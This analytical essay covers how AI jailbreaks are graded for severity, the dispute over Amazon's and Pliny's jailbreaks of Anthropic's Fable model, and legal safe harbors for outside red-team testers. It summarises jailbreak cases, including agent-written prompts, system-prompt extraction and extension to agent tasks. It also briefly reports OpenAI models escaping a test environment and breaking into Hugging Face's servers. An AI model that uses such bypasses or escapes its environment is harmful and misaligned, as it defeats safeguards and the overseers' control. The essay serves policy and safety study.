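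This gap is the best argument for the administration's caution. Only safeguards separate Fable from Mythos, so officials might reasonably have wondered whether a limited bypass could be extended. Anthropic replied that the technique unlocked only probably harmless requests, which the safeguards block as a safety margin, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Both points made a broader bypass less likely. A few days of tests on hard bugs would have provided better evidence than either, and the government could have asked for them before cutting anyone off.

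### Pliny's claim

Pliny the Liberator had announced a separate jailbreak of Fable soon after the model's release. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny used several AI agents to write the prompts and posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what Pliny said was Fable's system prompt.

Anthropic answered that this was not a real jailbreak. A spokesperson said a real one would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyber attack. In Anthropic's view, Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it had refused, which is possible with nearly every language model, and the separate classifiers were still working. Anthropic added that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable and that the rest contained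 general information that was already public. It had also reviewed recent use of the model and found no successful attempts to get dangerous material.

All of that may be true, and Anthropic can check it against its logs. Outsiders don't have the logs, so they can't tell which screenshots came from Fable. The argument about classifiers is also less decisive than it sounds, because refusal training is one of Fable's safeguards too, and Pliny apparently got past it. If the classifiers let the answers through because the answers were harmless, the classifiers worked correctly, but somebody still has to judge whether the answers were harmless.

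### A broken rule or a new capability

Anthropic used the word "jailbreak" inconsistently. In its answer to Pliny, it counted a technique as a jailbreak only if it gave meaningful help. Three weeks later, it defined jailbreaks as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, including a "minor" kind that reaches only the safety margin. Amazon's technique is a jailbreak only under the later definition.

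The broader definition, based on breaking a rule, is easy to apply because it doesn't require knowing what other models can do. A finder only has to show that the product normally blocks a request and that a different prompt gets the same help. But the number of jailbreaks then depends on how cautious the developer has been. A model without safeguards would have no jailbreaks, however dangerous its answers. Anthropic gave Fable a larger safety margin than any earlier model, which created more rules that testers could break without causing harm.

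The White House seems to have applied this definition very strictly. *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No* (Park, 2026) relays a WIRED report that officials wanted Fable to be completely immune to jailbreaks before it returned, which security experts called impossible. Officials lifted the controls a few days later, although Anthropic still said some jailbreaks would be found, so they must have either dropped the demand or meant something less strict.

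Defining a jailbreak by the capability it releases ties the definition to what people fear. But a developer then has to compare the jailbroken model with other tools before anyone knows whether a jailbreak exists. The developer can also reject a working bypass because its first results were harmless, and so miss an early warning of a worse one.

It seems best to call any way past a safeguard a jailbreak and to grade its severity by the capability it releases. Amazon's finding then counts as a jailbreak, and people can argue about whether it was serious.

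### How Anthropic's scale works

Anthropic took roughly this approach in July, when it published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It is developing the scale with its Glasswing partners, who include Google, Microsoft and Amazon. One of these partners is the company whose report led to the suspension, so that company is helping to write the rules for grading future reports.

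A grader scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, including other AI models. The top score of 4 is for output at an expert's level, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. Output that is often wrong scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to sort the good from the bad.
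- **Breadth** is how many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models somebody needs to get from the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter is keeping confidential, gets 0.

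The sum of the scores determines the level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If each were four times as serious, for example, a critical jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a low one.

Adding the scores makes sense if each extra point on an axis multiplies the danger. A technique that works on ten times as many targets and reaches ten times as many attackers could do about a hundred times the harm, and adding scores is a simple way to multiply these factors. But adding fails when one of the factors is zero. Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does. A famous, effortless jailbreak that works on everything but gives attackers no new capability would score 0 + 4 + 4 + 4, or 12 out of 16, although it adds no harm. The draft therefore stops scoring when capability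 gain is 0 and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

Graders can raise the resulting level at their discretion but can never lower it. They might raise it because one output is alarming by itself, no fix is likely soon, or the jailbreak is worse in combination with another. This rule prevents a company from arguing for a lower score later, but it also means that scores that start too high stay too high. If a quarter of the first scores are one level too high and a quarter one level too low, and reviewers correct all the low ones, the final levels will be a quarter of a level too high on average, which is acceptable for a safety scale.

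Anthropic's response depends on the finding's severity level. For the most severe level, such as a jailbreak that criminals are already using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying temporary protections as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels day and night.

### Log4Shell at two dates

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, the flaw in the Log4j logging tool that an Alibaba engineer reported in 2021. In its example, somebody jailbreaks a model in December 2021 and the model finds the flaw. The draft assumes that no other tool or model could have found it then, so capability gain is well above 0 and the grader goes on to the other axes.

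As an illustration, suppose the grader gives 4 for capability gain, 2 for ease of weaponization and 1 for discoverability. If the technique finds only this flaw, its breadth is 0 and the total is 7 out of 16, which looks low for one of the worst software flaws ever found. The draft lists a new, critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software as a reason to raise the level, so the grader should raise it.

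A jailbreak that makes a present-day model find the same flaw would be rated informational. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so capability gain is 0 and scoring stops. The model does the same thing in both cases, and the rating differs only because the tools available to everyone else have changed.

A CJS level therefore needs a date. It also needs a list of the comparison tools, because a grader who forgot the scanners would reach a very different result.

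### The rival axes, and both scales on Amazon's finding

Before Anthropic published its scale, CNAS suggested four axes for rating how serious a jailbreak is. Universality is whether the jailbreak works for a single prompt, many prompts in one field, or many prompts in several fields. Depth is whether it works for one question, a longer conversation, or a long task that the model carries out by itself. Unlocks is how dangerous the released material is, and already available material rates near the bottom. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

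The two scales mostly cover the same ground. The main thing missing from Anthropic's is depth, which matters for agents. CNAS notes, from Fable's own model card, that UK AISI found a jailbreak for single questions within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic evidently didn't count this jailbreak as universal. An attacker would much prefer the version that works on longer tasks, but a grader using CJS would have to account for that difference under capability gain or ease of weaponization. Anthropic's scale is better for reaching a severity rating, because CNAS sets no scores and doesn't explain how to combine its axes.

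Public accounts of Amazon's finding allow a rough grading on both.

| Axis | What the public record suggests | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| CJS: capability gain | 0, if Anthropic's comparison is right | how it does on bugs that weaker models miss |
| CJS: breadth | above 0, because it found several vulnerabilities | whether it works for other hacking tasks |
| CJS: ease of weaponization | middling: a simple request, then manual steps | how long the manual steps took |
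| CJS: discoverability | high, because programmers make such requests anyway | whether any attacker had used it |
| CNAS: universality | at most, many prompts in one field | whether it works in other fields |
| CNAS: depth | several steps, with people doing part of the work | whether an agent could do it all |
| CNAS: unlocks | low, again if the comparison is right | as for capability gain |
| CNAS: diffusion | wide | how many people could do the manual steps |

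The finding is informational on CJS, and its scores of 2 for breadth, 2 for ease and 4 for discoverability don't count. If another grader thought it saved attackers a little work and gave capability gain a 1, those scores would count and the total would rise from 0 to 9 out of 16. The first point for capability gain matters far more than any other, and for the Amazon finding it depends entirely on tests that Anthropic ran on its own product.

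Under the CNAS axes, a cautious official could still cite the wide diffusion to call the finding serious, because CNAS has no rule that a jailbreak that offers nothing new is harmless. CNAS published its proposal on 26 June, when it still regarded the severity as contested. Four days later, Anthropic's comparison gave people a reason to score unlocks low.

In its draft, Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable should block, and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Whichever severity scale is used, Fable's exploit demonstration appears to break that rule, even though Anthropic described the technique as involving only routine defensive work. If every other model could write the same code, the breach did little harm, but it still violated more than the safety margin.

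### Developers grading themselves

A developer that gives a low score to a jailbreak of its own model avoids a rushed repair and some bad publicity. The ban on lowering a level only partly solves this problem, because the developer can still give a low score at the start. After FAR.AI's comparison of models, for example, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind told WIRED that the results weren't a comprehensive assessment of Gemini because not all jailbreaks are equally severe. Jailbreaks do vary in severity, but his argument would be more persuasive if someone outside Google had graded them.

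Outside graders have interests too. A bounty firm looks more useful when it finds many jailbreaks, and a company that sells a rival model may gain from a high severity score. Governments can be too cautious, since officials take the blame for an attack but seldom for a product that people couldn't use.

One American proposal would have the government set the levels. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that AI has no common standard of measurement and that companies currently oversee themselves. It would have NIST, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies write a hazard scale covering weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control. The scale would be patterned on the categories the US uses for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories, and would grade AI models and the safeguards they need. Officials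 would still have to grade individual jailbreaks, but they could do so against a fixed account of what the safeguards are meant to prevent.

### A baseline that moves

Graders measure capability gain against a baseline that rises with each new model, and a developer can't control how well its rivals protect theirs.

Suppose two companies each release a model that can find flaws no human expert could, and somebody jailbreaks both. If each company counts the other's jailbroken model as an existing tool, both will score capability gain at 0 and neither will have to respond urgently, even though the two jailbreaks have greatly increased what attackers can do. Graders could avoid this by comparing each model only with tools attackers could use before either jailbreak appeared. They would also have to repeat the comparison after a major release, since a score from June may be too high by December.

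The opposite mistake is to keep the baseline fixed while other models improve. An official told Axios that models at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration, but other companies' models were bound to reach that level. Moussouris expected many, including some with downloadable weights, to match Fable and Mythos within months. Once that happens, restricting one American product does little to stop an attacker.

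### Why graders disagree

Even honest graders can measure different things. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 jailbreaks the bounty firm 0DIN already knew about worked on Fable on its first day. 0DIN had counted 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 on Opus 4.8. Hall expected to find more on Fable once access returned, because the suspension had cut the testing short. Anthropic said that all the jailbreaks reported so far were minor. Both 0DIN and Anthropic may be right, because the number of jailbreaks that work doesn't measure how much the answers help.

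0DIN also has its own severity score, which runs from 0 to 10. As 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* explains, the formula is

score = 10 × (0.25·BV + 0.15·BM + 0.3·RT + 0.3·FD)

where BV is the share of developers affected, BM is the share of models affected, and the last two terms cover the range of subjects and how dangerous the outputs are. Suppose a jailbreak works perfectly on every subject and produces the most dangerous outputs possible, but affects only one of five developers and one of ten models tested. It scores 10 × (0.05 + 0.015 + 0.3 + 0.3), or about 6.7. A jailbreak of a uniquely capable model such as Mythos could therefore never score higher than that, although CJS might well put it at the top. A jailbreak that works everywhere gains points from 0DIN, but may lose them on CJS if it only releases things that many models can already do.

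0DIN's score suits a bounty firm that wants to know how many companies to warn. CJS is better for deciding whether a finding is an emergency. The two scores measure different things, so comparing them directly is misleading.

Two graders using the same scale will also differ. If their errors on each of the four axes are independent, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, the error in each grader's total has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, and the difference between the two totals has a standard deviation of about 2 points. On a 16-point scale with five levels, that is often enough to move a jailbreak up or down a level. A low score near the stop at zero could move by much more.

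### Biology has no equivalent

CJS covers only hacking, and no developer seems to have published an equivalent for biological weapons. A grader could apply the CNAS axes to biological weapons, but the axes have no scores, so the grader would still have to rely mostly on their own judgement.

Adapting Anthropic's scale would take more than new examples. Anthropic could give the same code to eight other models and see which found the bugs. Testers might need a secure laboratory and months of work to find out whether a model's instructions would help somebody make a pathogen, and they couldn't safely try the last steps. Specialists can estimate how much a model's answers would help by reading them, as they do for Anthropic's biological bounty, but their estimates will be harder to check.

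A biological scale would also need to score breadth differently. An attack on one vulnerability stops working once people install a patch, so it is fair to give it 0 for breadth. Nobody can patch the human body that way, and a jailbreak that gives out a single correct recipe for a dangerous pathogen could be worse than one that helps with a hundred ordinary hacks. Under the present rules, a grader would have to use discretion to raise the score every time, so a biological scale should let one sufficiently dangerous answer reach the top level.

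### Since July

Anthropic asked for comments on its draft, and the industry has since taken up the idea. In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*). The system grades capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's four axes.

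A common scale would let a finder compare how two companies graded the same report, which is impossible now. On its own, it wouldn't take the grading away from the companies. No developer seems to publish scores for the jailbreaks it receives yet, and no government appears to have adopted either scale. Because the White House declined to publish its evaluation framework, developers' customers and most researchers can't tell how officials would grade the next Amazon report.

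### Testing the graders

An independent body could test fairly cheaply whether any of these scales works. It could collect 40 jailbreaks that developers have already fixed, ranging from rude poems to serious help with hacking, and write up the evidence for each in the same format. Graders from developers, governments, bounty firms and universities would then score every jailbreak without consulting each other. The write-ups would hide the developer's name where possible, though some graders would recognise their own products.

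The trial would show how often two graders choose the same level and which axis they disagree about most. If most disagreements were about capability gain, for example, the scale would need better rules for the comparison with other tools.

It would also show whether developers underrate jailbreaks of their own models. For each jailbreak, the body would compare the affected developer's score with the average of everyone else's. If those differences have a standard deviation of one level, their average over 40 jailbreaks would have a standard error of about 0.16 of a level, so a habit of scoring half a level too low would be easy to detect. The body could then check whether the same developer was as lenient when scoring jailbreaks of its competitors' models.

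Graders can agree and all be wrong, so for ten of the hacking jailbreaks the body should also measure capability gain directly. It would give the jailbroken model and several weaker ones the same hard, unpublished bugs to find, count what each found, and see which graders had come closest. Amazon's finding would be a good one to include, because Amazon and Anthropic both have the report and the result would show whether the technique could ever have reached anything that Haiku 4.5 couldn't.

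Officials would have to decide how serious a jailbreak must be before a government should take a product away from all its users, because no trial can settle that. They could publish the threshold before the next report arrives.

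## Whether outside testers are free to test and to speak

Graders can score only the jailbreaks that people report, and testers may have reasons not to report them. Most developers' usage policies forbid the requests needed to test for jailbreaks, so anyone who reports a finding also admits to breaking the rules.

### Which rules a tester may break

Suppose a tester uses an ordinary account to see how easily a chat assistant will write insults about a colleague. The first request breaks the usage policy and therefore breaches the terms of service, the contract every user accepts, so the company can close the account or sue. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and several other developers all prohibited jailbreaks.

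Testers also worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. It lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation or goes beyond the access they have, and many violations are also crimes. A jailbreak tester logs in with a valid account and enters prompts as any user would, so it is unclear whether the law applies. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it covers only people looking for "a security flaw or vulnerability", which may not include someone testing for racist answers.

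Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. If a court treated a model as a copyrighted work and its safeguards as such measures, a jailbreak might count as circumvention.

Laws in some places make it a crime to knowingly request certain material, particularly from image and video generators, whatever the reason, and developers cannot waive these laws.

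### What has happened so far

Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney did so most often. Longpre's group withheld most of the details to protect the researchers involved, so readers can't check how many cases there were or what caused the suspensions.

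The paper does describe one case, involving one of its authors, the artist Reid Southen. After Southen first reported that Midjourney's images copied existing works, the company banned him and changed its terms to threaten legal action over attempts to infringe copyright. He opened two more accounts and finished the project, but Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees. In another case, researchers ran only a small experiment on Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because repeated failed jailbreaks led to suspension.

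Lawsuits are still mostly a fear for testers, since no AI developer seems to have sued a good-faith tester over a jailbreak. The closest example comes from the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI. When OpenAI tried to have the suit dismissed, it claimed that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. Because OpenAI was responding to a lawsuit, an ordinary tester can learn little from this example.

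Testers can also face legal claims over contracts or trade secrets. In July 2026 a US judge ordered a security firm, Paradigm Shift, and a former contractor for another company, Magnet Forensics, to take down research on an iPhone flaw that had been public for a month. Magnet said the work came from a secret capability that the contractor had used while under contract, while Paradigm Shift said it was independent. *Policy Pulse* points out that safe harbors deal with anti-hacking laws and don't cover such claims. The order matters most to testers who have signed a confidentiality agreement or seen a developer's internal systems, because they have more secrets to give away than someone who has only used a public chatbot.

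| Risk | Known cases in AI testing | Can a developer's promise remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Losing an account | several | yes |
| A suit over the terms of service | general threats from Midjourney | yes |
| A suit under the hacking law | none known | yes, for that developer's own systems |
| A suit under section 1201 | none known | yes, for that developer's own works |
| A trade-secret suit | none known, though the iPhone case is a warning | only if the promise covers it |
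| Prosecution | none known | no |

### The 2024 safe-harbor proposal

Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbor, is a promise not to sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows the company's disclosure rules. The developer would treat the research as authorised under the hacking law, make no claim under section 1201, and waive any terms of use that restricted it. In return, testers would respect other people's privacy, avoid damaging the service, report what they found promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

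Several companies already had safe harbors, but these covered ordinary security flaws, such as those that let someone break into an account. Meta and Anthropic also kept sole discretion to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith. The proposal would remove that discretion, because a company could use it to deny protection to a tester whose findings embarrassed it.

The second commitment, a technical safe harbor, would protect testers' accounts. Universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance and give them access keys, so the developer could trace any misuse to the organisation that vouched for them. The University of Michigan already does something similar for researchers who want Meta's social media data. Alternatively, the developer could suspend accounts as usual, then restore those of genuine researchers through an appeal with published criteria.

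OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft of the proposal, though the paper found its scope still somewhat ambiguous. Anthropic's disclosure policy of February 2025 didn't go as far. It excludes red-teaming and adversarial testing of its models, and whether a researcher acted in good faith is left to Anthropic's "sole determination". Anthropic welcomes jailbreak reports at a separate address, but the policy's promise not to sue doesn't cover the testing behind them. The policy also excludes people who live in countries under US sanctions.

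The British government plans a legal defence for security researchers, but it may not help testers much. According to *Policy Pulse*, it would cover only about 300 of the country's 69,600 cyber security professionals. Those covered would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability, without confirming it or assessing its severity. If the same rule applied to prompts, testers could not report a success rate, because measuring one means repeating an attack that has already worked.

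### Why the Copyright Office refused an exemption

Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers exemptions from section 1201. In the round that ended in 2024, a group of academics and an industry group called the Hacking Policy Council supported an exemption for research on the trustworthiness of AI. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the exemption would have covered research on harmful outputs, including biased, sexually explicit and copyright-infringing ones. Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office, recommended refusing it. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the decision, accepted all her recommendations that October, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

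Perlmutter's main reason was that the researchers probably didn't need an exemption. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), she considered the barriers they said they had to get past:

- **Accounts.** A login is a real access control, and hacking one could break the law. But somebody who opens a new account after a ban is using a valid password, and most district courts that have considered the matter don't call that circumvention.
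- **Rate limits.** These cap how many requests a user can send in a given time. A researcher whose program waits before trying again is obeying the limit, and OpenAI's own instructions explain how to do it.
- **Safeguards.** A lock opens only for someone with the right key, but a nearly endless variety of prompts will get through a filter. A jailbreak prompt also seems to go through the same processing as any other prompt. Any penalty comes from the company's terms of service.

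She thought the gibberish that Zou and colleagues added to their requests came closest to circumvention, but doubted that even this bypassed a model's training any more than a cleverly worded prompt does.

Perlmutter also found no proof that section 1201 had stopped anyone. The Baidu researchers had lost accounts, but they didn't say that copyright law had deterred them from getting round the suspensions. Southen had got round his, and nobody had sued him. The safe-harbor paper described a chilling effect but gave no specific example of research abandoned because of section 1201. Perlmutter concluded that the real obstacle was the companies' control over their own platforms, and an exemption couldn't make a company keep an account open.

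The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the Copyright Office on these exemptions, agreed with the Register of Copyrights about accounts and rate limits but supported an exemption anyway. It thought using a jailbreak to extract a hidden system prompt would be circumvention, and it gave more weight than she did to academics who said section 1201 had discouraged them.

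The refusal is better for testers than it sounds, because Perlmutter called their research valuable and probably non-infringing. She also warned that an exemption might wrongly imply that similar work outside it was illegal. A company that sued over a jailbreak prompt would have to explain why the Office was wrong. But she addressed only what was likely "on this record", and a court could decide differently, especially about system prompts. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that Suzy Wilson, an official at the Office, also stressed that the refusal was not a judgement on the research itself.

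The next round is under way. Petitions for new exemptions were due on 24 August 2026, and on 28 October the U.S. Copyright Office sorted the proposals into ten classes. According to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), supporters must send their evidence by 7 December, opponents have until 22 February 2027, and replies are due on 22 March. It is unclear from the Office's summary whether any class covers AI research. If none does, supporters will probably have to wait for the following round. If one does, they will need to name a project that somebody dropped because of section 1201, evidence that was missing in 2024.

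### HackerOne's promise and its limits

In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard promise that its customers can adopt. According to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026), an adopter agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to sue over it, to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and to support the researcher if somebody else brings a claim over the authorised work. The announcement doesn't mention keeping testers' accounts open.

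The promise applies only to AI systems that the adopter owns or controls. A shop could adopt it for its help-desk assistant, but couldn't make it on behalf of the developer of the underlying model. Covering the 0DIN jailbreak, which affected models from six makers, would have required a separate promise from each maker.

It is also hard to tell who has adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbor. Neither SiliconANGLE nor Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* names an adopter, and no public list seems to have appeared since. HackerOne's 2022 safe harbor for ordinary software became widely used, so the AI version may spread too. Until it does, a tester has to check whether each company's policy covers model behaviour as well as conventional security flaws.

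### Why developers want some limits

A developer can't easily tell why someone keeps asking a model for weapons instructions. Suppose 1,000 accounts do this in a month and 20 of them belong to good-faith testers. If reviewers recognise 90 per cent of the testers but wrongly accept 5 per cent of everyone else, they will approve 18 testers and 49 other people. Requiring researchers to apply would reduce mistakes, since most curious users wouldn't bother, but a serious attacker might still apply.

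Longpre and colleagues argue that safe harbors wouldn't help attackers, because only people who had followed the rules could claim protection afterwards. That argument works well for the legal safe harbor, since a court can examine a tester's conduct later, but less well for protection from account suspension. By the time a developer discovers that a supposed researcher was lying, that person may already have harmful instructions from the model. Suspensions also help make universal jailbreaks hard to develop, and a tester protected from suspension wouldn't face that obstacle.

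University approval deals with much of this problem, but it leaves out the hobbyists who found many of the early jailbreaks. An appeal process is fairer to them. A developer could restore an account suspended over a good-faith jailbreak that produced insults, and still require prior approval for tests involving pathogens.

Protecting users' data is an easier case. Under Anthropic's disclosure policy, testers must not attack other people's accounts, must go no further than they need to prove a vulnerability exists, and must report any private data they see by accident. These rules barely restrict a careful tester, because invented secrets in a test account prove a prompt injection just as well as real ones. Developers can also fairly object to tests that slow the service for customers. Perlmutter raised a related concern that heavy unauthorised use of a model could make it harder for a company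 to offer free or cheap access.

Testing for illegal material is harder to protect. A company that permitted people to make its image generator produce child sexual abuse material could be inviting a crime, and its permission wouldn't protect the tester from prosecution. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to issue guidance and, where appropriate, create safe harbors of their own for this kind of testing.

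### What testers inside the companies may publish

Some testers avoid these problems by working with the developer's permission. They get better access than testers without it, but usually have to let the developer review what they publish.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's. They have company equipment and a place to work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR will publish its risk assessments and that Anthropic can't veto its conclusions. Anthropic can, however, require METR to redact some sensitive information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some of what evaluators see could help malicious actors or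 is commercially sensitive.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact anything in it that wasn't public. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers advance faster. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR noted no specific redactions made at Anthropic's request.

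METR had also kept the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material, so readers know how much they are relying on METR's judgement. Participants in the biological bounties have no comparable right under their confidentiality agreements, and adding one would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

OpenAI announced similar arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Its four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each work within an agreed scope and publish independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. When the company needs time to fix a jailbreak, a delay is easier to justify than a permanent redaction, provided the assessor can eventually publish without further permission.

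Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't hold Anthropic to account, because Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time and the two organisations are too close. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, but that doesn't address friendships. METR's openness about the redactions is some evidence that it will say things Anthropic might prefer to leave out. A better test will come when METR reaches a conclusion that could delay a profitable release.

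### The OpenAI dismissals

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who can answer their questions. At the start of October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of a July incident in which its models escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had asked METR for an independent audit, and Korbak was METR's technical contact, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). METR published a detailed report in late August.

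OpenAI said publicly that a thorough investigation found the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but gave no specific reasons and didn't link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

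The researchers had given their side the day before that public statement, in a four-page letter and separate posts. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, in person and not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had read an executive's email. She said the company had given her access to the email for recruiting, and that she had asked for the access to be removed when she no longer needed it. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. All three denied leaking concerns to a news site about monitoring the company's Astra model.

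Both sides could be partly right. An employee assigned to talk to METR could still send it something that company rules prohibited, and a company could enforce such a rule more strictly against people who had become inconvenient. Outsiders would need to know which messages OpenAI objected to, which rules those messages broke, and whether it had punished other employees for similar conduct, but OpenAI has published none of this.

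The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end or restrict its work with METR. OpenAI didn't end that work, and METR became one of the embedded assessors in November. But an OpenAI employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong may answer METR's questions more cautiously than the rules require, and METR may never learn what that employee left out. A written list of what staff may share with evaluators, and who can approve exceptions, would help even if OpenAI was right to fire all three.

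### How to find out whether legal fear suppresses reports

Farid Johnson of the Knight Institute, which campaigns for safe harbors, writes that many researchers don't report the flaws they find, but doesn't estimate how many. Researchers may stay silent because they fear a lawsuit, but also because they fear losing an account, don't know where to send the report, or expect no reply.

The evidence in the safe-harbor paper came from informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues. Longpre and colleagues admit that this left out people who had avoided the research altogether, whose accounts are essential to a study of deterrence. Participants said that researchers sometimes chose milder attacks to study, or shared findings only with close friends. Both habits could hide dangerous flaws, but informal discussions can't show how common these habits are.

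A good survey would start with a broad list of people able to do this work, including students and hobbyists. It would ask whether they had found a flaw in the past year and kept it to themselves, and if so, why. Documents from the time would be more convincing than memories. An email from a university lawyer advising a team to stop, or a research plan with one company's model crossed out, would be the kind of specific example the Copyright Office couldn't find.

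Companies could also compare how many valid reports they receive before and after they adopt a safe harbor. Suppose adopters go from 40 a quarter to 60, while similar companies without one go from 40 to 50. The safe harbor may then account for about 10 of the extra reports. But a company that adopts one may also start paying more or answering faster, which would attract more reports even without a safe harbor.

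A developer could separate these causes with an experiment, inviting 4,000 qualified people to test a product and dividing them at random into four groups of 1,000. The first group would get the usual invitation, the second a promise not to sue, the third a promise not to suspend their accounts, and the fourth both promises. If 50 people in the first group and 80 in the second sent valid reports, the difference would be 3 percentage points with a standard error of about 1.1, which would be fairly strong evidence that fear of being sued matters. If only the groups with protected accounts sent more reports, Perlmutter's diagnosis would look right, and campaigners should put more effort into appeals against suspension than into copyright exemptions.
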